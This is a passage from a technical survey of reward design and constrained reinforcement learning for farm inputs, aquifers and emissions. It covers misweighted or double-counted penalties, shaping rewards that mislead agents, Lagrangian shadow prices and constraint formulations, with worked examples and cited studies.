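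The reward was a weighted sum, with nitrogen, water and leaching subtracted every day and the value of the crop added at harvest. The first four rewards measured profit in dollars per hectare under different prices, and the fifth added a charge for leaching.

| Reward | Yield, per kg | Nitrogen, per kg | Water, per litre/m² | Leaching, per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Profit | 0.158 | 0.79 | 1.1 | 0 |
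| 2. Free water | 0.158 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Free fertiliser | 0.158 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 4. Doubled fertiliser price | 0.158 | 1.58 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 5. Leaching charge | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The trained policies gave these results for a Florida field with 1982 weather. The first row shows the results of following a production guide that local experts wrote for farmers.

| Policy | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (litres/m²) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) |
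|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production guide | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 |
| 1. Profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 |
| 2. Free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 |
| 3. Free fertiliser | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 |
| 4. Doubled fertiliser price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 |
| 5. Leaching charge | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 |

When the reward gave fertiliser cost a weight of zero, the agent had no penalty for using more. It applied about a hundred times as much nitrogen as the profit agent, equal to the maximum dose on about 125 days. It harvested only 13 kg more maize and used slightly less water, which together were worth about $15 per hectare. At the real fertiliser price, it would have lost about $14,000.

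When water was free, the agent irrigated six times as much as the profit agent for 3.6% more maize. Leaving out the price of water also increased nitrogen leaching from 36 to 59 kg, although both agents applied 200 kg of nitrogen, presumably because the extra water washed more of it down.

Doubling the fertiliser price lowered nitrogen use by 40 kg, which is one step in the agent's list of doses. Yield fell by almost 5%, but leaching fell by only about 1 kg. Raising the price of an input does little to reduce pollution if the crop had been absorbing most of the fertiliser the agent cut.

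In the fifth result, the agent whose reward included a charge for leaching surprisingly leached slightly more nitrogen than the agent rewarded only for profit. The profit agent also scored higher on the leaching reward, with 1,673 points against 1,651, so the fifth policy was not optimal for its own reward. Tao and colleagues note that the policies they evaluated may not have been the best from training. The scores differ by about 1%, so the result probably reflects imperfect learning rather than an effect of the charge. Most of the improvement over the production guide, from 213 kg to 36 kg, needed no leaching charge, because leached nitrogen is fertiliser that the farm has paid for.

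They repeated the experiment for Zaragoza, Spain, using 1995 weather. The profit agent used 330 litres of water per square metre and produced a yield of 10,477 kg, while the free-water agent used 1,068 litres and produced 10,923 kg. Leaching was 5.6 kg under the free-water agent, 4.1 kg under local farmers' usual practice and zero under the profit agent, so a leaching charge could hardly have reduced the profit agent's leaching.

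### Prices too small to matter

*Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, also penalized leaching, but the penalty was almost certainly too small to have an effect. The reward gave a weight of 0.1 to each kilogram of plant growth, nitrogen and leached nitrate. On a simulated Florida field without irrigation, the agent applied 80 kg of nitrogen and lost 33 kg to leaching, while standard practice lost 65 kg with the same amount applied.

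But the charge explains little of that reduction. The agent gained only 3.2 points from the 32 kg drop in leaching, compared with 164 from growing 1,638 kg more plant matter. It fertilised at a better time, so the crop absorbed more nitrogen and less was left to leach. In Iowa, where leaching was only 0.12 kg, the charge was about 0.01 points of a total of 2,147.

A large weight can have just as little effect if the quantity it multiplies is small. In *Intelligent Agricultural Management Considering N2O Emission and Climate Variability with Uncertainties*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) set penalties of 30 per kilogram of leached nitrate and 100 per kilogram of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that fertilised soil releases. They simulated maize in Michigan and trained one agent with the leaching penalty, one with the nitrous oxide penalty and one with both.

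| Charges | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Nitrous oxide (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaching only | 11,190 | 140 | 0.0009 | 0.314 |
| Nitrous oxide only | 10,549 | 140 | 0.21 | 0.223 |
| Both | 11,305 | 180 | 0.175 | 0.251 |

The agent trained with both penalties lost about 5 points for leaching and 25 for nitrous oxide. Its crop was worth 2,261 points, and 960 were deducted for fertiliser and water. The two penalties together were a little over 1% of the crop's value. If we apply all the weights to the agent trained with only the leaching penalty, it gets about 1,307 points, more than the 1,271 of the agent trained with both. As in Tao's experiment, imperfect learning seems to have mattered more than the environmental penalty.

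Before training, the designer can multiply each weight by the quantity expected in a normal season and compare the results. This also catches mismatched units. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025), which presents a crop simulator for reinforcement learning, gives an example reward that adds fertiliser and irrigation and multiplies the sum by one constant. Fertiliser is measured in kilograms per hectare and water in centimetres. At Tao's prices, a centimetre of water costs about 14 times as much as a kilogram of nitrogen, so one constant cannot reflect both prices.

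### Moving the harm and counting it twice

In Wang's experiment, penalising only nitrate leaching or only nitrous oxide emissions reduced the penalised harm, while the other was higher. Penalising both doesn't guarantee that both will fall. When Wang and colleagues raised temperatures in the simulator and retrained the agent, the new policy leached much less nitrate than the old one but released more nitrous oxide. The reward penalised both, but the savings on leaching, fertiliser and water outweighed the larger nitrous oxide penalty.

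Penalizing one harm can also cause another that the reward does not penalize. In *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*, Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025) compared several rewards on Dutch winter wheat, using 39 years of historical weather as the test. They measured the nitrogen surplus, the nitrogen supplied to the field minus the nitrogen in the harvested grain. A large surplus tends to pollute. A negative one means the harvest removes more nitrogen than the field receives, which exhausts the soil over time.

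| Policy (medians) | Fertiliser (kg/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | Nitrogen lost (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Profit (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 290 | 120 | 46 | 9.93 | 1,490 |
| CropGym reward, β = 10 | 210 | 50 | 48 | 9.61 | 1,460 |
| Tao's leaching weights | 140 | −11 | 35 | 9.05 | 1,390 |
| Efficiency reward | 190 | 27 | 43 | 9.43 | 1,440 |
| Standard practice | 220 | 53 | 45 | 9.61 | 1,490 |

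The agent with the leaching charge lost the least nitrogen, partly by depleting the soil. The charge on fertiliser alone probably doesn't explain this, because the CropGym agent was charged twice as much per kilogram, relative to the value of grain, and still applied 210 kg. The agents also differed in more than their prices. Baja and colleagues trained the first three with limits on surplus and efficiency, though these did not keep their median surplus within the intended range of 0 to 40 kg.

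Their own reward avoids a price per kilogram. The agent scores up to 1 point for keeping both the surplus and the nitrogen efficiency within their target ranges, and yield adds to the score only when both are in range. More grain therefore can't make up for a surplus outside its target range. However, the reward scores all surpluses from 0 to 40 kg equally, and an optimiser given the future weather ended with a surplus of 39.9 kg.

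A second charge for soil exhaustion would be reasonable because it is a separate harm, but charging for one harm under two names is a mistake. Suppose the wetland in the aquifer example lost only 1 a year. Heavy pumping would then be better overall, returning 64 compared with 60 for preserving the aquifer. If the designer charges 1 for lost habitat and another 1 for fewer birds, though both describe the same loss, heavy pumping appears to return only 55. The agent therefore preserves the aquifer, and the total return to everyone is 4 lower.

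The charge for excess nitrogen in the study by Wu and colleagues also counts some of the nitrogen more than once. Each time the agent fertilises beyond an allowed total, the reward subtracts a charge for the entire excess so far. If the agent applies two 40 kg doses above the allowance, it is charged for 40 kg and then for 80 kg, so the first dose is counted twice. The reward also subtracts the ordinary fertiliser charge and a charge for any nitrogen that leaches. A steep penalty may help discourage overuse, but its size no longer measures the damage.

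*NDRL* (2025), a study of cotton, penalises crop stress instead of penalising water and fertiliser directly. Stress already lowers the yield, so the penalty partly counts the same loss twice. It may still help the agent learn, since stress appears long before the harvest.

### Charges that keep an agent from learning

A farming agent pays for fertiliser on the day it applies it and gets nothing back until the crop has grown. Early in training, when it fertilises more or less at random, its rewards mostly reflect the costs, so it may learn to do nothing.

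When Tao and colleagues hid the variables that a farmer cannot easily measure, every agent they trained by reinforcement learning on the profit reward ended up applying no nitrogen and no water. They solved the problem by training a second network to copy the decisions of an agent that had access to all the variables. The copy lost only about 1% of the profit in Florida.

Newer agents based on language models have similar trouble. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to manage crops in three simulators. When the reward subtracted the cost of farm inputs and the model answered without first writing out its reasoning, training often stalled at a policy of doing almost nothing. The model learned much better policies when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. On a crop-rotation task whose reward had no input costs, the two versions did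 equally well. The benefit of reasoning may depend on the model, because a single trial with a Llama model showed the opposite.

The agent also needs observations that show whether the crop needs an input. Gui and colleagues scored policies on a scale where 0 means doing nothing and 1 means following scripted farming rules. The reasoning model scored between 4.4 and 5.4 under most sets of observations. When the researchers hid the soil's water and nutrient state, its average score fell to 0.94 because it kept paying for applications the crop didn't need.

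They also tried leaving the costs out of training. A reasoning model trained only to maximise yield improved on profit, water and nutrient objectives when the prompt described them. Training on yield, profit and water together raised scores on those three objectives by only a further 0.55 to 0.67, where scores ranged from 3.9 to 6.2. If this works outside simulators, a designer could change a price without retraining the agent.

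A very high penalty doesn't make up for poor information or imperfect learning. Solow and colleagues rewarded a potato-growing agent for yield and subtracted 10,000 whenever water washed fertiliser off the field. Agents that could observe rainfall and the fertiliser on the soil surface caused less runoff than agents that could not, but they still caused some. An agent that does nothing causes no fertiliser runoff. The designer should therefore compare every trained policy with doing nothing before attributing low pollution to the penalty.

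### Rewarding a full reservoir

Designers often reward progress towards a goal to give an agent earlier feedback. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this can go badly wrong. In their three-state example, the agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay where it is or move to the goal, which gives a reward of M and sends it back to the common state.

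With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full trip takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If the designer gives the agent 5 points in the intermediate state because it leads to the goal, a full trip earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and loses 1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

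The theorem covers rewards that mix the true reward of each state with its value, the future reward that a good policy can expect from it. Any share of value in the mix, however small, leads the agent to the worst result if M is large enough and ε small enough. The theorem applies only to this three-state example, but the paper identifies two features that should make other environments vulnerable: the agent can reach the most rewarding states only rarely, and it can stay in a promising but unrewarding state indefinitely.

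A reservoir kept for droughts has both features. Suppose releasing the water in a drought is worth 20 to a town, and the reservoir then takes four years to refill. The designer adds a bonus of 6 for each year in which the reservoir is full, since a full reservoir prepares the town for drought. Ignoring discounting, releasing the water would gain the agent 20 but lose it four bonuses, worth 24, so it keeps the reservoir full even during a drought. A bonus would make sense if a high water level were valuable in itself, for example to fish that spawn along the shore. The charge in the aquifer example makes sense for the same reason, because a Low water table directly harms the wetland.

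Learning the reward from people's choices can introduce the same mistake. An engineer choosing between a full reservoir and a half-empty one will probably pick the full one because of what it makes possible later. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps, a common method for learning rewards recovers the value of each state instead of its reward.

Designers can still give early feedback safely with a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The agent gains the bonus when the reservoir fills and loses it when the level drops. Specifically, at each step it receives γ times the bonus attached to the next state, minus the bonus attached to the current one. Over time these gains and losses cancel out, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change which policy is best. For the same reason,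 they cannot protect the wetland. Protecting it requires that the agent lose reward for every Low year and never get it back.

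## Setting a limit on use or damage as a constraint

A regulator may be able to say how much damage to a wetland is too much without knowing what the wetland is worth. Water permits, fishing quotas and emissions caps set limits of this kind. To build such a limit into a learning agent, the designer leaves the damage out of the reward and caps its total. The designer then doesn't have to choose a price for the damage, although every limit implies one.

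### The constrained problem

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. If c is the cost at each step and d is the limit, the problem is

maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

subject to: the expected value of c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … is at most d

The cost can be in any unit, such as kilograms of nitrate or tons of carbon dioxide. In the aquifer example, let the cost be 1 in every year that starts Low and 0 otherwise. The total is then the discounted Low time, which is 9 if the agent always pumps heavily. Suppose a regulator caps this total at 4.5.

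A policy that always takes the same action at a given water level can't use any of the allowed Low time without exceeding the cap. Pumping lightly every year complies and returns 60, but its Low time is zero. Pumping heavily uses twice the allowance. Alternating between heavy pumping and rest has a Low time of 4.7, just over the cap.

Randomised policies do better. Rawat describes the standard way to find the best one, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Instead of solving for the policy, the planner solves for the discounted time spent on each state-action pair. For the aquifer, the planner maximises

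6 × (High, light) + 10 × (High, heavy) + 7 × (Low, heavy)

subject to three conditions:

- total High time = 1 + 0.9 × [(High, light) + (Low, rest)]
- total Low time = 0.9 × [(High, heavy) + (Low, heavy)]
- total Low time ≤ 4.5

The first two conditions ensure that the agent can only be in a state if it started there or took an action that leads there. The objective and conditions are linear in the unknown times, so linear programming solves the problem. The solution is 5 discounted years of light pumping, 0.5 of heavy pumping in the High state, and 4.5 of heavy pumping in the Low state, for a return of 30 + 5 + 31.5 = 66.5.

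The probability of each action in a state is the discounted time spent on that action divided by the total discounted time in that state. The agent pumps heavily in 0.5 of its 5.5 discounted High years, so the policy is to deplete the aquifer with probability 1/11 each year while it is High, and to pump heavily every year after that. The aquifer is almost sure to be depleted eventually. The chance that it is still High is 15% after 20 years and below 1% after 50.

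### Multipliers and shadow prices

A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it can't write down this linear program. Most learning methods turn the limit back into a price. They multiply the excess cost by a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract it from the return:

L = return − λ × (cost − d)

This quantity is the Lagrangian. For any fixed λ, maximising it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. The method then adjusts λ between rounds of learning:

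new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η × (cost − d)

Here η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of violating the constraint.

For the aquifer with a cap of 4.5, the highest value of the Lagrangian depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Policy with the highest L | Highest L |
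|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always heavy | 73 |
| 1 | Always heavy | 68.5 |
| 13/9 | Either, or any mixture of the two | 66.5 |
| 2 | Always light | 69 |
| 3 | Always light | 73.5 |

Each figure in the last column is an upper bound on the return of any policy that complies with the cap. For such a policy, cost − d is zero or negative, so L is at least as high as its return. The lowest bound, at λ = 13/9, is 66.5, which is also the best return that a compliant policy can reach. The duality gap, which is the difference between these two values, is therefore zero.

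The multiplier at the lowest bound is the shadow price of the limit. Raising the cap from 4.5 to 5.5 would increase the best return by 13/9, or about 1.44. An agent preserves a full aquifer when the yearly penalty is above this same value. For an agent that starts with a depleted aquifer, the shadow price is 16/9.

A shadow price measures what the limit costs the farm and doesn't include damage to the wetland. Each discounted Low year allowed by the cap earns the farm 1.44 and does 3 in damage to the wetland. After subtracting this damage, the best policy under the cap is worth 66.5 − 13.5 = 53, less than the 60 from always pumping lightly. A regulator with a rough estimate of the damage could compare it with the shadow price and see that the cap is too loose.

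### Why the gap is zero

The return is not a simple function of the policy, so it isn't obvious that penalty weights can find the best compliant policy in general. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for a broad class of problems. The proof again uses the discounted time spent on each state-action pair. For any weighted average of two policies' times, some randomised policy produces those times, and its return and its use or damage are the same weighted averages of theirs. As the limit loosens, the best return therefore rises along a curve that never bends upwards, so the lowest upper bound equals the best compliant return.

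The theorem requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which is that some policy must meet every limit with room to spare. Light pumping does so under a cap of 4.5, since it spends no time in Low. Under a cap of zero, no policy can. The duality gap is still zero in an example this small, but the multiplier update can never lower λ, so any overshoot in λ is permanent.

The result holds only if randomising is allowed. If a regulator required one fixed action for each water level, the best compliant return would be 60, but the lowest upper bound would still be 66.5, leaving a gap of 6.5.

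Paternain and colleagues also show that using a neural network to represent the policy adds little error. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the two policies' shares of discounted time differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). This bound is ten times ε at γ = 0.9 and a hundred times ε at γ = 0.99, so an agent that gives more weight to future rewards needs a more accurate network.

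### A factory with a carbon budget

Rawat applied these methods to a simulated factory. Each day the factory makes up to three units of a product, which it sells for 10 each when there is demand. Dirty energy costs 2 per unit and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide, while clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. The discount factor is 0.95. Rawat set the budget at 31.35 discounted tons, 30% of what the most profitable policy would emit, and trained each learner ten times.

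| Method | Return | Emissions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum within the budget | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
| Q-learning without a budget | 257.8 | 99.08 | none |
| Q-learning with a multiplier | 178.4 | 28.44 | 1.40 |

The exact shadow price is 1.20 per ton because switching one unit of production from dirty to clean energy costs 3 more and saves 2.5 tons. An exact planner would switch from using only dirty energy to using only clean energy as the charge rises past this price. To use the full budget, the optimal policy chooses between the two at random in one state.

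Q-learning with a multiplier kept average emissions below the budget and earned about 4% less than the optimum. Part of that difference arises because Rawat stopped each test run after 100 days, which leaves out 1% to 2% of the return. The multiplier settled at 1.40, which is 17% too high. At this value, an exact planner would use only clean energy and emit at most about 17 tons, so the learned policies were not optimal for that multiplier. Emissions also varied widely, with a standard error of 3.60 tons. This implies a standard deviation of about 11 tons across the ten runs, so some of them probably exceeded the budget.

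Rawat's other example is a vehicle engine that moves from low to high mileage and can be replaced by its owner. The budget allows replacement in at most 20% of discounted periods. Replacing every high-mileage engine would exceed the budget, so the best compliant deterministic policy never replaces one and returns 3.45. A policy that replaces a high-mileage engine with 41% probability uses the budget exactly and returns 4.67. The gain of 1.22 over never replacing equals the shadow price of 6.09 times the budget of 0.2.

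Many managers would find a randomised rule hard to defend. In these two examples, using a fixed rule instead lowers the return by 26% for the engine and 10% for the aquifer.

### When no fixed price gives a compliant policy

Knowing the correct shadow price isn't enough to find the correct policy. At a price of 13/9, the pumping agent earns the same penalised reward whether it always pumps heavily, which breaks the cap, or always pumps lightly, which leaves the allowance unused. The optimal policy ties with these two for the highest penalised reward, so maximising that reward doesn't single it out.

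*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. The agent can stay in a region, but it must leave the base at every step. Choosing at random between the two permitted moves satisfies both requirements. Suppose the designer instead gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed reward for each step in a region. If both regions' rewards are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time, and has no reason to divide the other half evenly. If one region's reward is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays there forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward.

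Updating the multiplier doesn't solve the problem either. In the aquifer example with η = 0.1, suppose the learner finds the best policy exactly in each round and every round starts with a full aquifer. The multiplier goes 0, 0.45, 0.9, 1.35, 1.8, and then alternates between 1.35 and 1.8 forever. The policy alternates with it between always heavy and always light. The Low time averaged over rounds is 4.5, as required, but a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either a Low time of 9 or a policy that uses none of the allowance.

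Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore treat the multiplier as part of the state that the policy takes as input. They train one policy and keep updating the multiplier while the trained agent runs, so the multiplier records how far the agent has fallen short of each requirement. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent meets its limits in the long run with probability one, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. In a simulated patrol of four regions, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

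A limit that is met only in the long run can be exceeded for many years first, which matters for a wetland. Suppose the aquifer is allowed to be Low in at most half of all years. A regulator raises the price of a Low year by 0.05 after each Low year and lowers it by 0.05 after each High year, and the agent always acts as if the current price were permanent. The system settles into a cycle of ten High years followed by ten Low years, with an average profit of 6.35 a year. But if the price starts at zero, the agent depletes the aquifer at once and leaves it Low for 37 years before the price is high enough to make it stop pumping. Starting the price at 1.8 would avoid this delay.

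A limit on an average can also be met when breaches cancel out. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a game in which a learner picks policies and a regulator picks multipliers. The guarantee covers the average over all rounds, so a mixture of one policy that always strays into danger on the left and another that always strays into danger on the right can look safe. In the paper's simulations of Amazon warehouses, a single learned policy met every limit, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

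### What the limit applies to

The regulator in the aquifer example probably did not intend to permit the loss of the aquifer. The cap permits this loss because it applies to an average, and because discounting gives less weight to late damage. The next table compares several policies that start with a full aquifer.

| Policy | Return | Average discounted Low time | Share of years Low in the long run | Chance that Low time exceeds 4.5 |
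|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always light | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Ten years High, ten Low, repeated | 63.3 | 2.6 | 50% | 0% |
| Light for seven years, then always heavy | 66.2 | 4.3 | 100% | 0% |
| Deplete with a chance of 1/11 each year | 66.5 | 4.5 | 100% | 49% |
| One coin toss: always light or always heavy | 66.5 | 4.5 | 0% or 100% | 50% |
| Always heavy | 73 | 9 | 100% | 100% |

**Discounted totals.** Every policy except always pumping heavily meets the cap on discounted Low time, including one that waits seven years and then permanently depletes the aquifer. This is possible because the unused allowance grows while the agent waits. If the agent keeps the water table High for a year, its remaining 4.5 becomes 4.5/0.9 = 5 in the next year's terms. After seven years it has grown to 9.4, which is more than the 9 that permanent depletion uses. A discounted limit therefore always permits permanent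 damage if the agent waits long enough. The designer can reduce the problem by using a higher discount factor for Low time than for the reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) already allows for this by giving the safety cost its own discount factor.

**Long-run averages.** A rule that the aquifer may be Low in at most half of all years excludes every policy that depletes it permanently. But it doesn't restrict any particular period, so a century of depletion followed by a century of recovery complies. Longer cycles also earn the farm more, because it stops pumping less often. The rule suits reversible damage, such as a lowered water table over sand, but does little to protect a species that would die out during the first Low period.

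Expected damage can stay within a limit even when individual runs far exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this with an agent that earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage each time it goes left, and stops when it goes right. If damage must never exceed 5, the agent goes left five times and then stops. If only the expected damage is limited to 5, the optimal policy goes left with a probability of 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average, but under the second, about a third of runs do more than 5 units of damage and 16% do at least 10.

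*Saute RL* (2022) measured the same effect in a simulated driving task. Three methods that limit expected cost had average costs of 14 to 17 during training, but in the worst 1% of runs the cost was at least 64. The method with the lowest average, 13.7, had the worst tail, 83. *Saute RL* instead adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so that the policy can take fewer risks as the budget runs out. This reduced the average cost to 0.2 and lowered the task score only from 2.91 to 2.81.

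A limit on each run's total can still leave an agent too much freedom over timing. It could empty a reservoir in June, refill it by December and still meet a limit on the year's net withdrawals. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits that the running total must meet at every moment, which would rule this out.

The regulator can set a limit that applies at every step, either by forbidding the Low state altogether or by capping the volume pumped in any one year. This is the easiest kind of limit to explain and monitor. In the aquifer example, it allows only light pumping. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers limits of this kind that must hold even during training. Under such a limit, an agent learning on a real aquifer can't try heavy pumping to see what happens, so someone has to specify in advance which actions are safe.

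**The chance of a breach.** A chance constraint allows a breach with a small probability, such as 10%. It can be looser than a limit on the average because it ignores how large a breach is. Suppose discounted Low time may exceed 4.5 in at most 10% of runs. The agent could pump heavily from the start with a probability of 10% and otherwise wait seven years before depleting the aquifer. It would earn 66.9, more than the best policy under the cap on the average earns, and its average Low time would be 4.8.

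*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can guarantee a chance constraint, though the two are not equivalent. For example, by Markov's inequality, holding the average Low time to 0.45 ensures that at most 10% of runs exceed 4.5, but it cuts the best return to 60.65.

Designers also need to say whether the allowed chance of damage applies to each year or to the whole period. An aquifer with a 1% chance of collapse each year has a 39% chance of collapsing within 50 years. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the requirement to stay safe throughout with a limit on the average chance of being unsafe at each step, which is easier to train on. Meeting this limit is necessary for safety but not sufficient, though adding a margin to it protects the system up to a chosen horizon.

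### Computing policies for stricter limits

Limits on expected totals are popular partly because linear programming can quickly find the best policy within them, if the policy may randomise. For deterministic policies, and for most other types of limit, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gave a fast approximation algorithm for deterministic policies under a single limit. It left out chance constraints because no fast method can approximate them while keeping strictly to the limit. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, allowed a small overshoot instead. The algorithm finds a policy that returns at least as much as the best compliant policy and exceeds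 each limit by at most a chosen ε. It covers chance constraints, deterministic policies under several limits, and mixtures of different types of limit, all of which had been open problems for over a decade. With a chance constraint, the policy may exceed both the budget and the permitted probability of a breach by up to ε.

The method gives the agent an artificial budget that it carries from state to state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides how much of the remaining budget to assign to each possible next state. This replaces the limit on the whole future with a check at each step that the step's use or damage plus the budgets assigned to the next states doesn't exceed the current budget. There are too many possible budgets to search, so the algorithm rounds them to a grid and considers the next states one at a time.

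In the aquifer example, the carried budget is the account that grows from 4.5 to 9.4. A deterministic policy needs this budget to treat two High years differently, which lets it wait seven years before depleting the aquifer and achieve a return of 66.2 instead of 60. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) likewise lets policies depend on a summary of the past as well as the current state.

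McMahan's main algorithm assumes a finite number of states, a known model and a small, fixed number of limits. A single aquifer or fish stock with a coarse grid of levels would fit these assumptions. For a basin with dozens of reservoirs, designers would have to use neural networks and accept weaker guarantees.

### Training neural networks under a limit

The dominant method in practice, according to Rawat, is PPO-Lagrangian. PPO is a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. It relies on the advantage of each action, an estimate of how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. PPO-Lagrangian estimates one advantage for the reward and one for the cost, and trains the policy on

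reward advantage − λ × cost advantage

After each policy update, it adjusts λ with the rule given earlier.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead applies the limit at each policy update, looking for the best policy close to the current one whose predicted use or damage is within the limit. An exact solution would give guarantees at every update, but the practical algorithm solves an approximation and can break the limit. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, found that Lagrangian methods generally kept to limits best. CPO and its relatives earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained learning, but sacrificed safety on the more complex robots.

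In Lagrangian methods, the multiplier λ tends to swing. The update adds up past breaches, so λ keeps rising until the policy complies. By then it is often too high, and the policy stays overcautious until λ has fallen too far. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, linked these swings to breaches during training. Their remedy was the PID controller, a tool from engineering that also responds to the size of the current breach and how fast the cost is changing.

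The remedy works if it is well tuned. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the strength of the response to changing costs in two simulated driving tasks. In one task, a setting of 1 gave an average cost of 35 and a setting of 0.001 gave 121. In the other, a setting of 1 was the worst of the three tried, with a cost of 114, while 0.1 gave 68. *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of PID settings was reasonably stable with several limits at once.

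Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these comparisons in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. They trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers to map the trade-off between reward and cost, and then compared the plain update with a PID update. Neither was consistently better. In a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 10, the average cost was within the limit with the plain update, at 7.8, but above it with PID, at 15.6. At a limit of 25 the order reversed, with averages of 26.7 for the plain update and 24.9 for PID. The PID costs at that limit had a standard deviation of 8.4 over ten runs, so some of the runs almost certainly exceeded it. They tried only one PID setting, and better tuning might have changed the ranking.

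The slope of the trade-off curve, which is again the shadow price, also varied within a task. In a task where a robot circles an area, tightening the limit to about 20 reduced reward only a little, but tightening it further reduced reward a great deal. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing a method at several limits. A water agency could use the same curve to see where a small change in a permit's limit would matter most.

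All of these experiments used robots, but a resource model with a few states may be easier. In Rawat's factory, the multiplier rose to 1.40 and stayed there, with almost no overshoot. The limits on Baja's wheat agents held less well.

Newer methods try to make the multiplier respond more smoothly. With the policy held fixed, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the optimal λ is either zero or the highest permitted value. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and change the objective to avoid it. Their method met the limit on average cost in all six settings they tested. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with limits that apply separately in each state, where a second neural network supplies the multipliers. Such a network can worsen swings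 in the multipliers and can penalise safe states that resemble dangerous ones. The paper proposes adding a penalty that takes effect as soon as a limit is breached, before the multiplier has adjusted.

No update rule can help if the limit is impossible to meet. An agent that starts with a depleted aquifer has a discounted Low time of at least 1, because the first year is already Low. Under a cap of 0.5, the multiplier would rise forever and profit would count for less and less in training. Other errors in the model or the code can cause a similar rise, so it is worth checking for an impossible limit before training. The designer can do this by training an agent to minimise discounted Low time and ignore profit. If even that agent exceeds the limit, the limit is probably too tight, though poor learning could also be the cause.

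Breaches during training are harmless in a simulator but cause damage on a real aquifer or fishery. If the multiplier starts at zero, the agent has no reason to comply until the first breaches have occurred. Starting with a high multiplier is safer but sacrifices some profit early on.

The designer can train on a tighter limit than the real one to allow for errors that remain after training. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) proved that a small, correctly chosen margin eliminates violations of a limit on an expected value. Halving the shortfall in reward takes about four times as many samples with their algorithm, compared with about 32 times as many with the earlier method that had the same guarantee. The shadow price gives a rough estimate of the return lost to a margin. Training the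 pumping agent to a cap of 4 instead of 4.5 would lower its best return by 0.5 × 13/9, or about 0.7.

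## Keeping the objectives separate and choosing among trade-offs

Before training starts, someone who sets a penalty or a limit has to decide how much the wetland matters. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) postpones that decision until after training. The agent receives a vector of rewards, one per objective, and the algorithm returns a set of policies. People then compare what the policies achieve and choose one.

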